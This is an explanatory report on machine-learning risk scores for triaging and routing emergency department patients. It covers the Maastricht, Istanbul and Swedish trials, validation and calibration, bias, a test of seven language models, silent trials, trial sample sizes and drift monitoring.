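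Trials could also randomise within the queue. *Learning Treatment Effects during Resource Allocation via Priority-Queue Randomization* (2026) proposes assigning applicants for public services to priority queues partly at random, while still favouring those with the greatest need. The method measures the effect of receiving a service at all before a deadline, but nearly everyone in an ED is treated eventually, and the harm comes from delay.

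### Maastricht: better predictions, same plans

The MARS-ED trial tested the RISKINDEX, a score from 0 to 100 for the risk of death within 31 days, based on age, sex and routine laboratory results such as creatinine, sodium, potassium and the blood count. In earlier tests at three other hospitals, its AUC ranged from 0.88 to 0.98 (van Dam, van Doorn and colleagues, 2024, *Machine learning for risk stratification in the emergency department (MARS-ED) study protocol*).

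Adults could take part if an internal medicine specialist was treating them and at least four laboratory results were available within two hours of the start of the visit. A computer assigned each patient to one of two groups. In both groups, the physician fully assessed the patient and then answered questions such as whether the patient's death within 31 days would surprise them. In the intervention group, a researcher then showed the physician the score and the average risk for ED patients of the same age and sex, and asked whether the physician wanted to change the plan.

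The trial ran from September 2022 to November 2024, and *Nature Communications* published the results in December 2025, according to a copy of the registry entry on Syfrah, a clinical-trial tracking website. The 1,303 patients had a median age of 69, and the hospital admitted 62.5% of them, according to ReachMD's medical news report *MARS-ED Trial* (2026).

| Predictor of death within 31 days | AUC |
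|---|---|
| RISKINDEX | 0.84 (95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.90) |
| Physician's rating of how ill the patient was | 0.76 |
| Physician's level of concern | 0.74 |
| Whether the death would surprise the physician | 0.73 |
| Three standard severity scores | 0.65 to 0.75 |

The score was higher than the physician expected for 26.6% of patients and lower for 24.6%, about 330 cases in total, but physicians changed only one plan. Admissions, length of stay and use of intensive care were similar in the two groups. A subgroup of physicians rated the score's added value as low.

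Chance probably doesn't explain this result. With one change among 644 patients, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate extends only to about 0.9%, below the 2% difference that van Dam and colleagues had planned the trial to detect. The timing is a more likely reason, because physicians saw the score after they had settled on a plan. Physicians also can't decide what to do from a risk of death alone. An 85-year-old with advanced cancer may have a very high score, but the physician already knows the prognosis and may have agreed with the family on comfort care.

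The trial may also understate the effect the score could have on a busy day, because it may have missed the patients whose physicians had the least time to think. Van Dam and colleagues expected that staff would sometimes be too busy to enrol patients, and the 1,303 participants were only about one in nine of the internal medicine patients who would normally visit over that period.

There were 45 deaths in each group, and nobody reported harm from the score. Physicians almost never acted on the score, however, so these results don't show that acting on such a score is safe. The numbers are also small, so the 95% confidence interval for the difference in mortality is wide, from about 2.6 percentage points lower with the score to 2.9 points higher.

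Unlike the Mayo score, the RISKINDEX needs blood results, which can take up to two hours, so it is available too late to decide where to place a patient first. The requirement for laboratory results also excludes many of the patients best suited to a chair, such as a 20-year-old with a sprained ankle who needs no blood test. The score could still help with later decisions, such as whether to move a seated patient to a monitored bed.

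### Istanbul: three triage systems in one department

The Istanbul results are much more dramatic. Boğa (2026), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management*, compared three ways of triaging 18,000 adults at Esenyurt Necmi Kadıoğlu State Hospital, which has about 3,000 emergency visits a day. Nurses triaged 6,000 patients with each system between 10 October and 1 November 2024:

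- **Infermedica**, a commercial tool from Poland. The nurse enters the patient's age, sex and one to three symptoms, and can add medical history and vital signs. The software asks follow-up questions, consults a database of medical knowledge and recommends an urgency category.
- **The Emergency Severity Index (ESI).**
- **The Manchester Triage System**, a European scale. The nurse follows a flowchart for the patient's complaint to one of five colours, from red (immediate) to blue (non-urgent).

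The study tested a way of setting patients' urgency, and Boğa reports no rule for sending them to chairs or beds. The wait in the table is the time from arrival to the first assessment by a physician.

| | Infermedica | ESI | Manchester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean wait, minutes | 14.95 | 25.06 | 34.94 |
| Complications in the ED | 265 (4.42%) | 429 (7.15%) | 615 (10.25%) |
| High use of resources | 29.9% | 41.4% | 48.7% |
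| Triage errors that affected treatment | 0.93% | 2.17% | 2.70% |
| Patients classed as "poor" risk | 593 (9.9%) | 613 (10.2%) | 1,198 (20.0%) |
| Mean satisfaction, out of 10 | 9.0 | 8.0 | 7.0 |

The odds of dying in the ED (deaths divided by survivors) were 0.39 times as high with Infermedica as with the Manchester system (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.47), and 0.61 times as high as with ESI. Only deaths during the ED visit counted. Boğa does not list which events counted as complications.

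If these differences were real and Infermedica caused them, using it instead of the Manchester system would prevent one complication for every 17 patients. Few treatments in emergency medicine have an effect that large, and a change in how nurses sort patients is even less likely to.

### Did chance decide who got which system?

Boğa writes that a computer randomly selected 18,000 people from all the eligible visits in the study period, then divided them among the three systems while balancing age and sex. But a nurse has to know which system to use when the patient arrives, and the full list of eligible visits exists only after the study period ends. The study also excluded anyone who visited more than once, and nobody could know at a patient's first visit whether they would return.

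Nurses may have used different systems with different patients, and the computer may have drawn 6,000 from each group afterwards. The selection would then have been random, but something else, such as the nurse or the shift, would have determined which system each patient got. Boğa repeatedly calls the study observational, which fits this reading, but also writes in the abstract that patients "were randomized equally".

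An ethics committee for non-interventional research approved the study in June 2025, seven months after the last patient's visit. It waived consent on the grounds that the study involved no intervention beyond standard care. But the hospital normally uses a three-colour scale, so all three systems departed from its routine. The paper mentions no trial registration, which would have fixed the outcomes in advance. It also doesn't describe any blinding of the treating physicians or of those who reviewed charts for errors.

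The groups also look different at baseline. The study sorted patients into good, moderate and poor risk by their vital signs on arrival, symptoms and preliminary diagnosis, using the same definitions for all three systems. Proper randomisation should make the shares nearly equal, but the Manchester group had twice as many poor-risk patients as the Infermedica group, a gap about 15 times its standard error. Either sicker patients went to the Manchester group, or the triage system influenced the risk classification.

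If the patients triaged with the Manchester system were sicker, this could explain much of the difference in complications. If 45% of poor-risk patients had a complication and nobody else did, the mix of patients alone would produce complication rates of 4.4% with Infermedica and 9.0% with the Manchester system, close to the reported figures. The mix would not explain the gap between Infermedica and ESI, because their shares of poor-risk patients were almost the same. Boğa's odds ratios for death adjust for vital signs and triage category, but the system being tested assigns that category.

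Interference between the three groups could explain the waiting times, because all three shared one department. Their average wait was 25 minutes, almost exactly the ESI figure. Infermedica patients may have been seen ten minutes sooner only because Manchester patients were seen ten minutes later. If so, giving everyone Infermedica would save no time.

### Could triage prevent so many deaths?

The paper's text and tables do not report the number of deaths, but the confidence intervals allow a rough estimate, because fewer deaths would have made them wider. They imply that roughly 800 patients died in the ED in 23 days: about 2.5% to 3% of the Infermedica patients, 5% of the ESI patients and 6% of the Manchester patients.

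These death rates are very high given that Boğa had excluded anyone with unstable vital signs or an immediate need for lifesaving treatment. The share of Istanbul's Manchester group that apparently died before leaving the ED was nearly as large as the 6.9% who died within 31 days in Maastricht, where the patients were much older and mostly admitted. If the study's average rate applied to everyone who came to the Istanbul hospital, its ED would have more than 100 deaths a day.

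The study's error rates also can't account for the difference in deaths. Triage errors that affected treatment were 1.8 percentage points more common with the Manchester system than with Infermedica, while deaths were about 3.5 points more common. Even if every extra error had caused a death, they would explain only about half of the extra deaths.

The remaining difference is that Infermedica patients saw a physician 20 minutes sooner. That can matter in a few conditions, but triage often changes the timing of treatment by less than that, even for very ill patients. Among the Kaiser patients with bleeding around the brain, Sax and colleagues found that undertriage delayed the order for a CT scan by 2.4 minutes and transfer or admission for definitive care by 7.7 minutes, but delayed drugs to lower blood pressure by 33 minutes.

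The Istanbul figures imply about 350 fewer deaths per 10,000 patients than with the Manchester system. Projections from other studies are far smaller. Ashour, Sami and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* that AI triage might prevent 12 to 38 missed critical illnesses per 10,000 visits, under assumptions about how common such illnesses are and where staff set the threshold. Triage alone is very unlikely to have produced an effect as large as the one in Istanbul.

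The triage error rates also need an explanation. Reviewers checked 300 charts per system, but none of the three reported rates is a multiple of one in 300. The paper's table shows 57, 130 and 162 errors, each among 6,000 patients, as if reviewers had checked every chart, and its p-values of less than 0.001 appear to depend on those larger numbers. The whole numbers closest to the reported rates are 3 errors in 300 charts for Infermedica and 8 in 300 for the Manchester system, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.13).

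The table lists 6,000 satisfaction scores per system, although only 12,800 of the 18,000 patients completed the survey. Every Infermedica patient gave a score from 8 to 10, every ESI patient from 7 to 9 and every Manchester patient from 6 to 8. The standard deviations imply that each group's ratings were split almost equally among its three scores. Ratings of a crowded emergency department by thousands of patients would normally vary much more.

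Boğa reports no financial ties to the makers of the systems and acknowledges that the study can't firmly establish cause and effect. Publishing the anonymised patient records and the allocation list would let others check what happened. Until then, a hospital should not use the 0.39 figure as an estimate of AI triage's effect on mortality, and the study is poor evidence even for a smaller benefit.

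### Sweden: choosing who gets the next ambulance

Randomised evidence on risk scores in emergency care is still scarce. *Clinical Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments* (Abdalhalim, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) identified six eligible studies and described none of them as randomised. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* (Saleem, Zare Bidoki and colleagues, 2026) covered a wider range of AI tools in the ED. Only 8 of the 20 studies in its analysis of real-world evaluation had tested a tool live or prospectively.

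The trial most relevant to routing took place before patients reached the hospital. In *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026) studied cases at two Swedish dispatch centres in which several low-priority patients were waiting when one ambulance came free. Their model estimated each patient's risk from the caller's answers and the dispatch nurse's notes. When a dispatcher selected the waiting patients, a computer randomly either marked the one with the highest risk score or marked no one. The dispatcher then talked to the nurses and chose which patient would get the ambulance.

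This design accounts for interference between patients. Sending the ambulance to one patient makes the others wait, but all of them belong to the same randomised group, so a gain for one patient at another's expense can't be mistaken for a benefit of the score. Spangler and colleagues counted a choice as correct if the chosen patient turned out to have the worst vital signs, or tied for the worst, on a standard scale that the model had not been trained to predict.

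| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Choices between waiting patients | 585 | 660 |
| Correct choices | 62.5% | 68.3% |
| Dispatcher chose the patient with the highest score | 54.0% | 80.9% |
| Median time from selecting the patients to dispatch | 202 seconds | 96 seconds |

Choosing at random would have been correct 55.7% of the time. Dispatchers did better than chance by about 7 percentage points without the score and by nearly 13 with it. If they had always followed the score, they would have been right 72.2% of the time, so overriding it made their choices worse on average.

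The evidence for the improvement is not strong, because the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.00 to 1.63. The researchers stopped at 1,245 choices instead of the planned 1,500 so that the study could go into a doctoral thesis. Some vital signs were missing, and Spangler and colleagues report that using a different random seed to fill them in can make the result non-significant. The group with the score had more cases than the group without it, possibly because some dispatchers tried again when they were not shown the score. The trial measured whether the sicker patient got the ambulance, not whether fewer people died.

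Still, the Swedish model changed what staff did, unlike the Maastricht model, even though the Swedish predictions were less accurate, with values between 0.58 and 0.75 on a measure equivalent to the AUC for yes-or-no outcomes. Dispatchers saw the predictions before they decided, and the predictions were directly relevant to that decision. A routing score at triage would be used in much the same way, although a triage nurse, unlike a dispatcher, can see the patient.

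In the RAPIDx AI trial, researchers randomised 12 South Australian EDs to use an AI tool or standard care for patients with raised troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle. The trial followed 3,029 patients for six months, according to the American College of Cardiology (2024). The tool influenced clinicians' decisions but did not improve clinical outcomes, as reported in the European Society of Cardiology's *AI to support heart attack diagnosis in the emergency department* (2024). Randomising whole departments meant that patients in the two groups mostly did not share queues, but with only 12 departments, ordinary differences between hospitals could hide a modest benefit or harm.

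## Testing a score before it influences care

A score can do well on past records and still fail with live patients. A hospital can catch many failures before the score affects care by testing it on past records, then on live patients with the output hidden, and only then in a trial. Official approval does not replace these tests. The US Food and Drug Administration had authorised 1,357 AI medical devices by December 2025, but researchers had evaluated only three for clinical effectiveness, according to HealthDay's *Huge Gap Exists Between Regulatory Authorization, Clinical Validation of AI Medical Devices* (2026).

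Several examples below use an invented hospital that has set aside 10,000 past visits for testing. Its score estimates each patient's probability of needing a bed. The hospital would send patients who score below 0.20 to chairs, which would apply to 2,000 of these visits.

### An outcome that reflects need

The outcomes that are easiest to extract from hospital records often describe what staff did, which may differ from what the patient needed. Suppose two patients have the same back pain, but one physician orders a CT scan and the other prescribes tablets and sends the patient home. A model trained to predict who gets a scan would learn from opposite labels for the same complaint. This matters because emergency physicians can differ twofold in how many resources they use and how often they admit patients, as Sax and colleagues note. Mayo's labels have the same weakness because they depended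 partly on scans and triage levels.

In the best-known example, from outside the ED, US health systems chose patients for extra help using an algorithm trained to predict spending as a stand-in for illness. Obermeyer and colleagues showed in *Science* in 2019 that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. The health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, so the algorithm scored them lower.

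*Benchmarking emergency department triage prediction models with machine learning* (2021) provides a public test set of more than 400,000 ED visits with three outcomes: admission, critical outcomes and return within 72 hours. Developers can use it to compare models on the same patients, but none of these outcomes measures whether a patient needed an ED bed. Critical outcomes, for instance, leave out patients who need a bed only because they have to lie down.

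A hospital can measure need more directly by asking clinicians to read a sample of records. They would judge, without knowing the score or the route, whether each patient needed to lie down, have continuous monitoring or get a treatment that the chair area can't provide. The Kaiser researchers did something similar for undertriage. Five physicians and three nurses wrote rules that a computer could apply, refined them on more than 400 records and checked 200 random records without seeing the computer's results. They agreed with the computer's results in 96% of cases. The disagreements mostly involved pain, long consultations and psychosocial problems, which records capture poorly and which can be reasons to give someone a bed.

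### Later patients and other hospitals

Developers often split their data at random, so the training and test sets contain patients seen in the same months by the same nurses. A stricter test is to train the model on data from 2023 and 2024 and test it on data from 2025. If the hospital added "flu-like illness" to its list of complaints in January 2025, a random split would put some of those patients in the training data, which could hide the model's errors on new complaints. A split by date would show how well the model scores patients whose complaint was absent from its training data.

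Testing a score at other hospitals matters because the same input can mean different things there. All 21 Kaiser hospitals used the same triage scale, but their undertriage rates varied threefold and their overtriage rates 2.5-fold, so a level 4 patient at one hospital may be quite unlike a level 4 patient at another. Similarly, high values of the Sydney admission score were right only about half as often at the rural American hospital as in the Sydney pilot.

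Few developers seem to do this testing well. Souza, de Oliveira and colleagues reviewed 19 studies in *Artificial Intelligence in emergency department triage* (2026) and identified a lack of external validation as a key problem. They concluded that many of the tools are not yet reliable enough for safe large-scale use.

### Calibration near the threshold

A score can be well calibrated on average and badly wrong where it matters. At the invented hospital, the total number of beds needed matches the prediction exactly:

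| Predicted probability of needing a bed | Patients | Expected to need one | Needed one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | 1,200 | 60 | 36 |
| 0.10 to 0.20 | 800 | 120 | 200 |
| Above 0.20 | 8,000 | 6,800 | 6,744 |
| All | 10,000 | 6,980 | 6,980 |

Just below the threshold, 25% of patients needed a bed, rather than the predicted 15%. The hospital would misroute 236 of the 2,000 patients it sent to chairs, rather than the predicted 180. It could correct the probabilities, or it could lower the threshold to 0.10, which would send 1,200 patients to chairs and misroute 36 of them.

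This check needs enough patients in the band next to the threshold. Chance could easily explain a gap of ten percentage points among 40 patients, but is very unlikely to explain the same gap among 800.

### Missed serious cases per 1,000 patients seated

Most misrouted patients lose some time, but a few could come to serious harm, and the hospital should count those patients separately. Suppose 10 of the 236 misrouted patients died, went to intensive care or had emergency surgery. The rate would be 5 per 1,000 patients seated, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 9.

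The count depends heavily on how "serious" is defined. The table applies three definitions to real patients whom nurses had judged less urgent. The Kaiser rates are calculated from the published counts.

| Patients | What counted as serious | Cases per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Kaiser, ESI levels 3 to 5 | A lifesaving intervention within an hour of arrival | 0.9 |
| Kaiser, ESI levels 3 to 5 | A longer list of critical interventions, at any time in the visit | 13 |
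| Mount Sinai, low-acuity area | Death, sepsis, surgery, two emergency treatments or any admission | 44 |

(In the second row, the few level 5 patients also counted if they used two types of resource.)

The hospitals differ too, but the definitions probably explain much of the nearly fiftyfold range. A hospital should therefore settle on its definition before it looks at the results.

The percentage of serious cases that staff or a model catch can be misleading without the number they miss. Mount Sinai's staff caught 89%, and the 11% they missed came to about five patients a day in the low-acuity area.

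Reviewing the missed cases can also show what information a score lacks. Nearly 12,000 of the undertriaged level 3 patients at Kaiser received concentrated dextrose, which treats low blood sugar. More than half of them were taking insulin or a sulfonylurea, both of which lower blood sugar. Mayo's model has no medication list, so it couldn't use this information. A finger-prick test at triage would detect the low blood sugar.

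### Better than the triage level alone?

A fair comparison requires seating the same number of patients under each rule. Suppose that seating everyone at levels 4 and 5 would also seat 2,000 patients at the hypothetical hospital. Of these, 1,400 would be seated under both rules, and each rule would seat 600 patients that the other would not.

| Who would seat the patient | Patients | Needed a bed | Serious cases |
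|---|---|---|---|
| Both rules | 1,400 | 126 | 4 |
| Only the score | 600 | 110 | 6 |
| Only the triage level | 600 | 150 | 5 |

The score misroutes 40 fewer patients, which is a real improvement. But it has one more serious case, and there are too few serious cases to tell which rule is safer. The 1,400 patients in the first row don't affect the comparison, because they would get a chair under both rules.

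Staff judgement is harder to beat. Zhang and colleagues built a model from Mount Sinai patients' age, sex, home area and previous visits, and the department area staff had chosen for them. Its AUC was 0.82, but staff choices alone performed about as well as the model at a similar cut-off, possibly because staff were already considering the same facts.

### Errors by race, language, age and disability

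A score can be accurate on average but often wrong for one group of patients. The best measurements of such gaps concern the ESI levels that nurses assign. At Kaiser, nurses undertriaged about 40 of every 1,000 Black patients and 31 of every 1,000 White patients. After adjustment for age, vital signs, other illnesses and hospital, the risk of undertriage was 18.5% higher for Black patients than for White patients, and 41% higher for Black men than for White women.

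In *Race and Ethnicity and Primary Language in Emergency Department Triage*, Joseph, Kennedy and colleagues (2023) compared 249,829 visits to seven US departments for five common complaints. For chest pain, the average triage level was 2.55 for White patients, 2.62 for Black patients and 2.68 for Hispanic patients. If every patient had been at level 2 or 3, these gaps would mean that, compared with White patients, 7 more Black patients and 13 more Hispanic patients in every 100 were at level 3, the less urgent level. Milder illness is unlikely to explain the gap between Black and White patients, because physicians gave Black patients more intensive work-ups for four of the five complaints. For shortness of breath, however, Black and White patients had the same average level.

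Dropping ESI would not necessarily reduce racial and ethnic disparities in routing. *Emergency Department Wait Times for Urgent Evaluation by Race, Ethnicity, and Language* cites evidence that hospitals that don't rely on ESI also send Black and Hispanic patients to lower-acuity areas more often than White patients with the same complaint.

Evidence conflicts on whether patients whose main language is not English are more likely to be undertriaged. Joseph and colleagues found that these patients were assigned slightly less urgent levels for three of the five complaints. At Kaiser, they had a 5% lower risk of undertriage, but the Kaiser rules count undertriage only if certain treatments, tests or admissions followed. If a rushed conversation without an interpreter hides a symptom, the physician may also miss the illness, and the data would then not show the undertriage.

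The findings on age also appear to conflict. Kaiser patients aged 80 and over had a 34% lower adjusted risk of undertriage than those under 30, while Nguyen found that the oldest patients had about twice the observed risk of younger adults at the same ESI levels. These findings can both be true because the Kaiser estimate adjusts for vital signs and existing illness and is based mostly on treatments, whereas Nguyen counted intensive care and deaths. Some very old patients die without aggressive treatment, often by their own choice.

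Neither the Kaiser researchers nor Joseph and colleagues recorded disability, although it can matter a great deal for seated care. A deaf patient may not hear a nurse call their name, and a patient with dementia may not report worsening pain. A wheelchair user with a minor illness may need a bed just for the examination. The hospital could record these needs at triage and let them override the score.

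Estimating the rate of serious outcomes in a small group also takes more data than one hospital usually has. If 100 of the 2,000 seated patients are Black and none has a serious outcome, the true rate for Black patients could still be as high as 30 per 1,000. Pooling data from several hospitals or years would narrow that range.

### How a model inherits a nurse's errors

There is much less evidence on bias in triage models than on bias in nurses' decisions, but a model that takes the ESI level as an input can pass on the nurse's mistakes. For example, in two groups of 1,000 equally ill patients, 200 in each group might need a bed. If nurses wrongly assign level 4 to 20 of those 200 in the first group and 30 in the second, a model that gives every level 4 patient a low score will misroute 50% more of the patients who need a bed in the second group.

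Removing race from the inputs would not fix this, because the error is already in the triage level. A standard test may not reveal the error. If the triage level also helps define the labels, as it did at Mayo, the prediction for an undertriaged patient who went home can count as correct.

Developers can check whether the ESI level makes a score less fair by training a second version without it and comparing the two versions' missed cases in each patient group, using an outcome that doesn't depend on the level. Leaving the level out, as the Kaiser fast-track model does, doesn't guarantee fairness, because the nurse also records the complaint and writes the notes.

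Other inputs carry similar risks. At Mount Sinai, the odds of a severe outcome were more than twice as high for walk-in patients from Queens as for those from Manhattan, and Zhang and colleagues suggest considering home area at triage. This might improve accuracy, but two people with the same symptoms would then get different scores because of their addresses, which in New York are closely related to race and income.

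Joseph and colleagues think machine learning could help reduce bias in triage, but warn that biased data could reinforce that bias. Under TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 reporting guideline for prediction models, researchers should report performance for key subgroups. Hospitals should ask vendors for the same figures, particularly the number of serious cases missed per 1,000 patients seated in each group.

### What a test of seven language models can establish

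Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, tested seven general-purpose language models on the records of 39,375 patients from a university hospital in Thessaloniki. The models received each patient's age and symptoms, plus vital signs and level of consciousness if the triage physician had recorded them. They had to assign an ESI level, choose a clinic or treatment area and predict admission. The researchers compared the answers with the physicians' decisions.

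| Model | Same ESI level as the physician | Weighted kappa | Unusable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 59.4% | 0.467 | 9.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 43.6% | 0.465 | 2.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 48.0% | 0.402 | 3.8% |
| Qwen 3 | 36.7% | 0.304 | 7.6% |
| Grok 4.0 | 34.2% | 0.261 | 7.1% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 39.5% | 0.258 | 2.1% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 40.1% | 0.176 | 3.8% |

Weighted kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and it penalises large disagreements more than small ones. It is more informative than the raw percentage of matching decisions, because a model that assigned level 3 to every patient would have matched 61% of the Kaiser nurses' decisions but would have a kappa of 0.

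In the study, the seven models differed widely from one another when given the same instructions. Each rated patients as more urgent, on average, than the physicians did. DeepSeek gave an unusable answer for almost one patient in ten, and the researchers left those cases out of the comparison. Counting them as disagreements would lower DeepSeek's match rate from 59% to 54%.

The study can't show whether a model or a physician was right when they disagreed, because the researchers did not track what happened to the patients after triage. If a physician assigned level 3, the model assigned the more urgent level 2 and the patient went to intensive care that night, the study would still count the model's answer as an error. The hospital also had no records of ethnicity, so the researchers could not check for ethnic bias.

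Some of the apparent errors may reflect local arrangements missing from the models' instructions. Claude Sonnet 4 matched the physician's choice of clinic or area for 67% of patients, but did very badly on orthopaedics, fast track and the shock room. The instructions listed orthopaedics as an option although the hospital has no dedicated orthopaedics department, and they gave no criteria for fast track. A model's choice for a patient with a broken wrist could therefore be sensible and still differ from the hospital's.

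The test also does not show how a model would perform at the triage desk, because physicians had already questioned the patients and written down what seemed important, which is a large part of triage. Companies have since released stronger models than these seven, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. The design would limit a test of newer models too, since even perfect agreement would only show that a model could reproduce the decisions of 25 physicians at one hospital.

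### Silent testing

Silent testing means running the model on live patients while hiding its output from staff. *The silent trial* describes testing a model this way that predicts whether infants have a blocked kidney. Its AUC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50, no better than chance, but no patient's care depended on the faulty version. The researchers found that the patients' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format had all changed. After they corrected for this, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent tests.

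Timing matters as much as accuracy for a routing score. If the vital signs reach the software 12 minutes after a patient arrives but the nurse decides where to seat the patient after five, even a perfect score comes too late to help. A silent test, which runs the score on current patients without showing it to staff, can measure this delay, how often inputs are missing, and whether the score would send more patients to chairs at noon than the area can hold.

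Testing a score before it influences care can also show how often it misses serious cases, but this takes a long time. If the score would assign 30 patients a day to seated care, a month of testing covers 900. Even if testing found no serious cases among them, the true rate could still be about 3 per 1,000.

Researchers have not agreed on how to run silent trials. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* identified 75 published examples and found no formal guidelines. Most of the trials reported technical measures such as the AUC, but far fewer checked the output against what was really wrong with the patients. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* also describes silent testing as useful but not yet standardised. An international project called CANAIRI is developing guidance, and its leader, Melissa McCradden, wants silent trials to become mandatory, according to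 Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). *Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) describes the lack of local evidence on performance, equity and safety as a major gap.

During a silent test, all patients still receive their usual care. The test can identify a patient whom the score would have sent to a chair and who later became very ill in a bed, but however well the hospital runs it, it can't show whether staff would have noticed as quickly if that patient had been in a chair.

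### Trialling the whole pathway

*AI as an intervention* argues that researchers should judge clinical AI by its effect on patients, ideally in randomised trials that measure benefit and safety. For routing, this means testing the score together with the threshold, the chairs and the staff who use them.

Two other reporting guidelines apply at this stage. DECIDE-AI (2022) covers small early studies in live care, where researchers can find out whether staff understand and follow the output. CONSORT-AI (2020) covers randomised trials. Researchers following it should report the software version, how staff used the output and what errors occurred, so that another hospital can tell exactly what they tested.

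The main safety question is usually whether the new pathway is acceptably close to the old one, not whether it is safer. To test this in a non-inferiority trial, researchers set a margin in advance, the largest increase in harm they would accept. The pathway passes if the whole 95% confidence interval for the increase is below the margin.

### How many patients a safety trial needs

Before the Mayo trial, about 2.4% of patients returned within 72 hours and were admitted. Suppose researchers would accept an increase of up to 0.5 percentage points, to 2.9%. They want a 90% chance of passing if the pathway makes no difference, and at most a 2.5% chance of passing if it raises the rate by the full 0.5 points. The number of patients needed in each group is:

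n = (1.96 + 1.28)² × 2 × p × (1 − p) / d²

Here p is the usual rate (0.024) and d is the margin (0.005). The figures 1.96 and 1.28 are the normal-distribution values for the 2.5% error and the 90% chance of passing. The result is 10.5 × 0.0468 / 0.000025, or about 19,700 patients per group. A department of Mayo's size would need about eight and a half months to see both groups. Halving the margin would quadruple the number of patients needed.

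The formula assumes that researchers randomise patients individually. If they randomise whole shifts or hospitals, they have to multiply the sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where m is the number of patients in each shift or hospital. The ICC (intraclass correlation) is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between shifts or hospitals. The ICC values below are invented.

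| What the researchers randomise | ICC | Multiplier | Patients per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual patients | None | 1 | 19,700 |
| Shifts of 50 patients | 0.01 | 1.49 | 29,300 |
| Hospitals with 5,000 patients each | 0.001 | 6.0 | 118,000 |

The last design would need about 24 hospitals in each group. Even a very small correlation matters when each hospital contributes thousands of patients.

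### Why the average hides the harm

Even a trial this large could miss serious harm, because a new routing rule changes the route of only some patients, as it did at Mayo. If it changes the route of one patient in ten and all the harm falls on them, a 0.5-point increase across the department means a rise from 2.4% to 7.4% in this group.

A trial could focus its analysis on the patients whose route the score would change. Staff would record their own choice of route for every patient before seeing the score. If the score agreed, the patient would follow that route; otherwise, a computer would randomly pick between the staff's choice and the score's.

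This makes the trial much more efficient. Suppose the researchers want to rule out a 2-point increase among the patients whose route would change. Across the whole department, that increase would be only 0.2 points.

| Patients analysed | Margin | Patients per group | Total visits needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.2 points | 123,000 | 246,000 |
| Only those whose route would change | 2 points | 1,230 | 24,600 |

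Both rows assume a usual rate of 2.4%. The second design needs a tenth as many visits to rule out the same harm, because the other 90% of patients no longer add random variation.

Researchers also have to report how often staff followed the assigned route. If staff almost never act on the score, as in Maastricht, both groups receive nearly the same care, so a large enough trial will probably show non-inferiority even if following the score would be dangerous.

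The trial should also compare deaths, unplanned transfers to intensive care and delays in urgent treatment among all patients, because the pathway can harm even patients whose own route it doesn't change. However, the trial may be too small to rule out a modest increase in any of these outcomes.

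## Monitoring a score in use, and the legal duties

A score that was accurate at launch can become unsafe because patients, staff and buildings change, and because routing changes the records the hospital uses to retrain it. The hospital needs to keep tracking what happens to the patients it seats, and to decide in advance when it would stop using the score. The law does not yet require much of this. The EU classes emergency triage systems as high-risk, but the duties start in December 2027 at the earliest. In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would probably treat routing software as a medical device. A decision tree on paper, like the one at Mayo Clinic Arizona, probably falls under neither set of rules.

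### How a working score goes wrong

*Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, a study of ED admissions during the COVID-19 pandemic, distinguishes data drift from concept drift. Data drift is a change in the inputs, such as more patients over 80. Concept drift is a change in how the inputs relate to the outcome, so that the same kind of patient now has a different result. Either can follow from ordinary events in a department:

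- **Patients:** A wave of influenza brings in many feverish older people, who were rare in the training data.
- **Staffing:** The only nurse who can place intravenous lines in the chair area leaves, so some patients who could once sit now need a bed.
- **Coding:** A software update moves infected wounds from "skin" to "infection". Under Mayo's tree, a level 3 patient with such a wound would lose priority for a chair.
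- **Building:** After Mayo moved to a larger building, a much smaller share of vertical patients went on to a bed.

Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, measured drift at a hospital in Perth, Australia. They trained a model on triage data from 2016 and 2017 to predict admission, then ran it on 455,496 later visits. They also tested versions retrained every three or six months.

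| | Training, 2016–17 | Unchanged, 2018–23 | Retrained every 6 months | Retrained every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.860 | 0.875 | 0.893 | 0.892 |
| Average calibration error, percentage points | 1.2 | 4.7 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Error in predicted beds per day | 0.04 | 7.4 | 4.0 | 4.5 |

The unchanged model's AUC was slightly higher than in training, but its probabilities became much less accurate. An error of 7.4 beds is about 12% of the hospital's roughly 62 daily admissions. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would have missed the loss of accuracy, and a routing threshold set as a probability would have sent the wrong number of patients to chairs.

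Patients' vital signs barely changed over the six years, but the recorded complaints changed a lot. Williams and colleagues measured this with the population stability index, which compares the share of patients in each category at two times. The index multiplies the change in each category's share by the logarithm of the ratio of the shares, then adds up the results. If chest pain rises from 10% to 25% of visits and everything else falls from 90% to 75%, the index is 0.15 × ln(2.5) + 0.15 × ln(1.2), or 0.16. Values above 0.1 count as moderate drift and those above 0.25 as high. The index for the complaint exceeded 0.25 in all but one quarter. Nurses choose the complaint, so a change in how they record it could produce such a shift even if the patients stayed the same.

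Retraining twice a year worked as well as retraining four times a year, but neither fully solved the problem. The retrained models' bed errors still grew, perhaps because each retraining used all the earlier data and so gave little weight to recent changes. A hospital should also recheck its score after any known change, such as a new complaint list, without waiting for the next scheduled date. Scores used in children's departments may need particular care. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* identifies these departments' highly variable seasonal demand as a possible source of drift.

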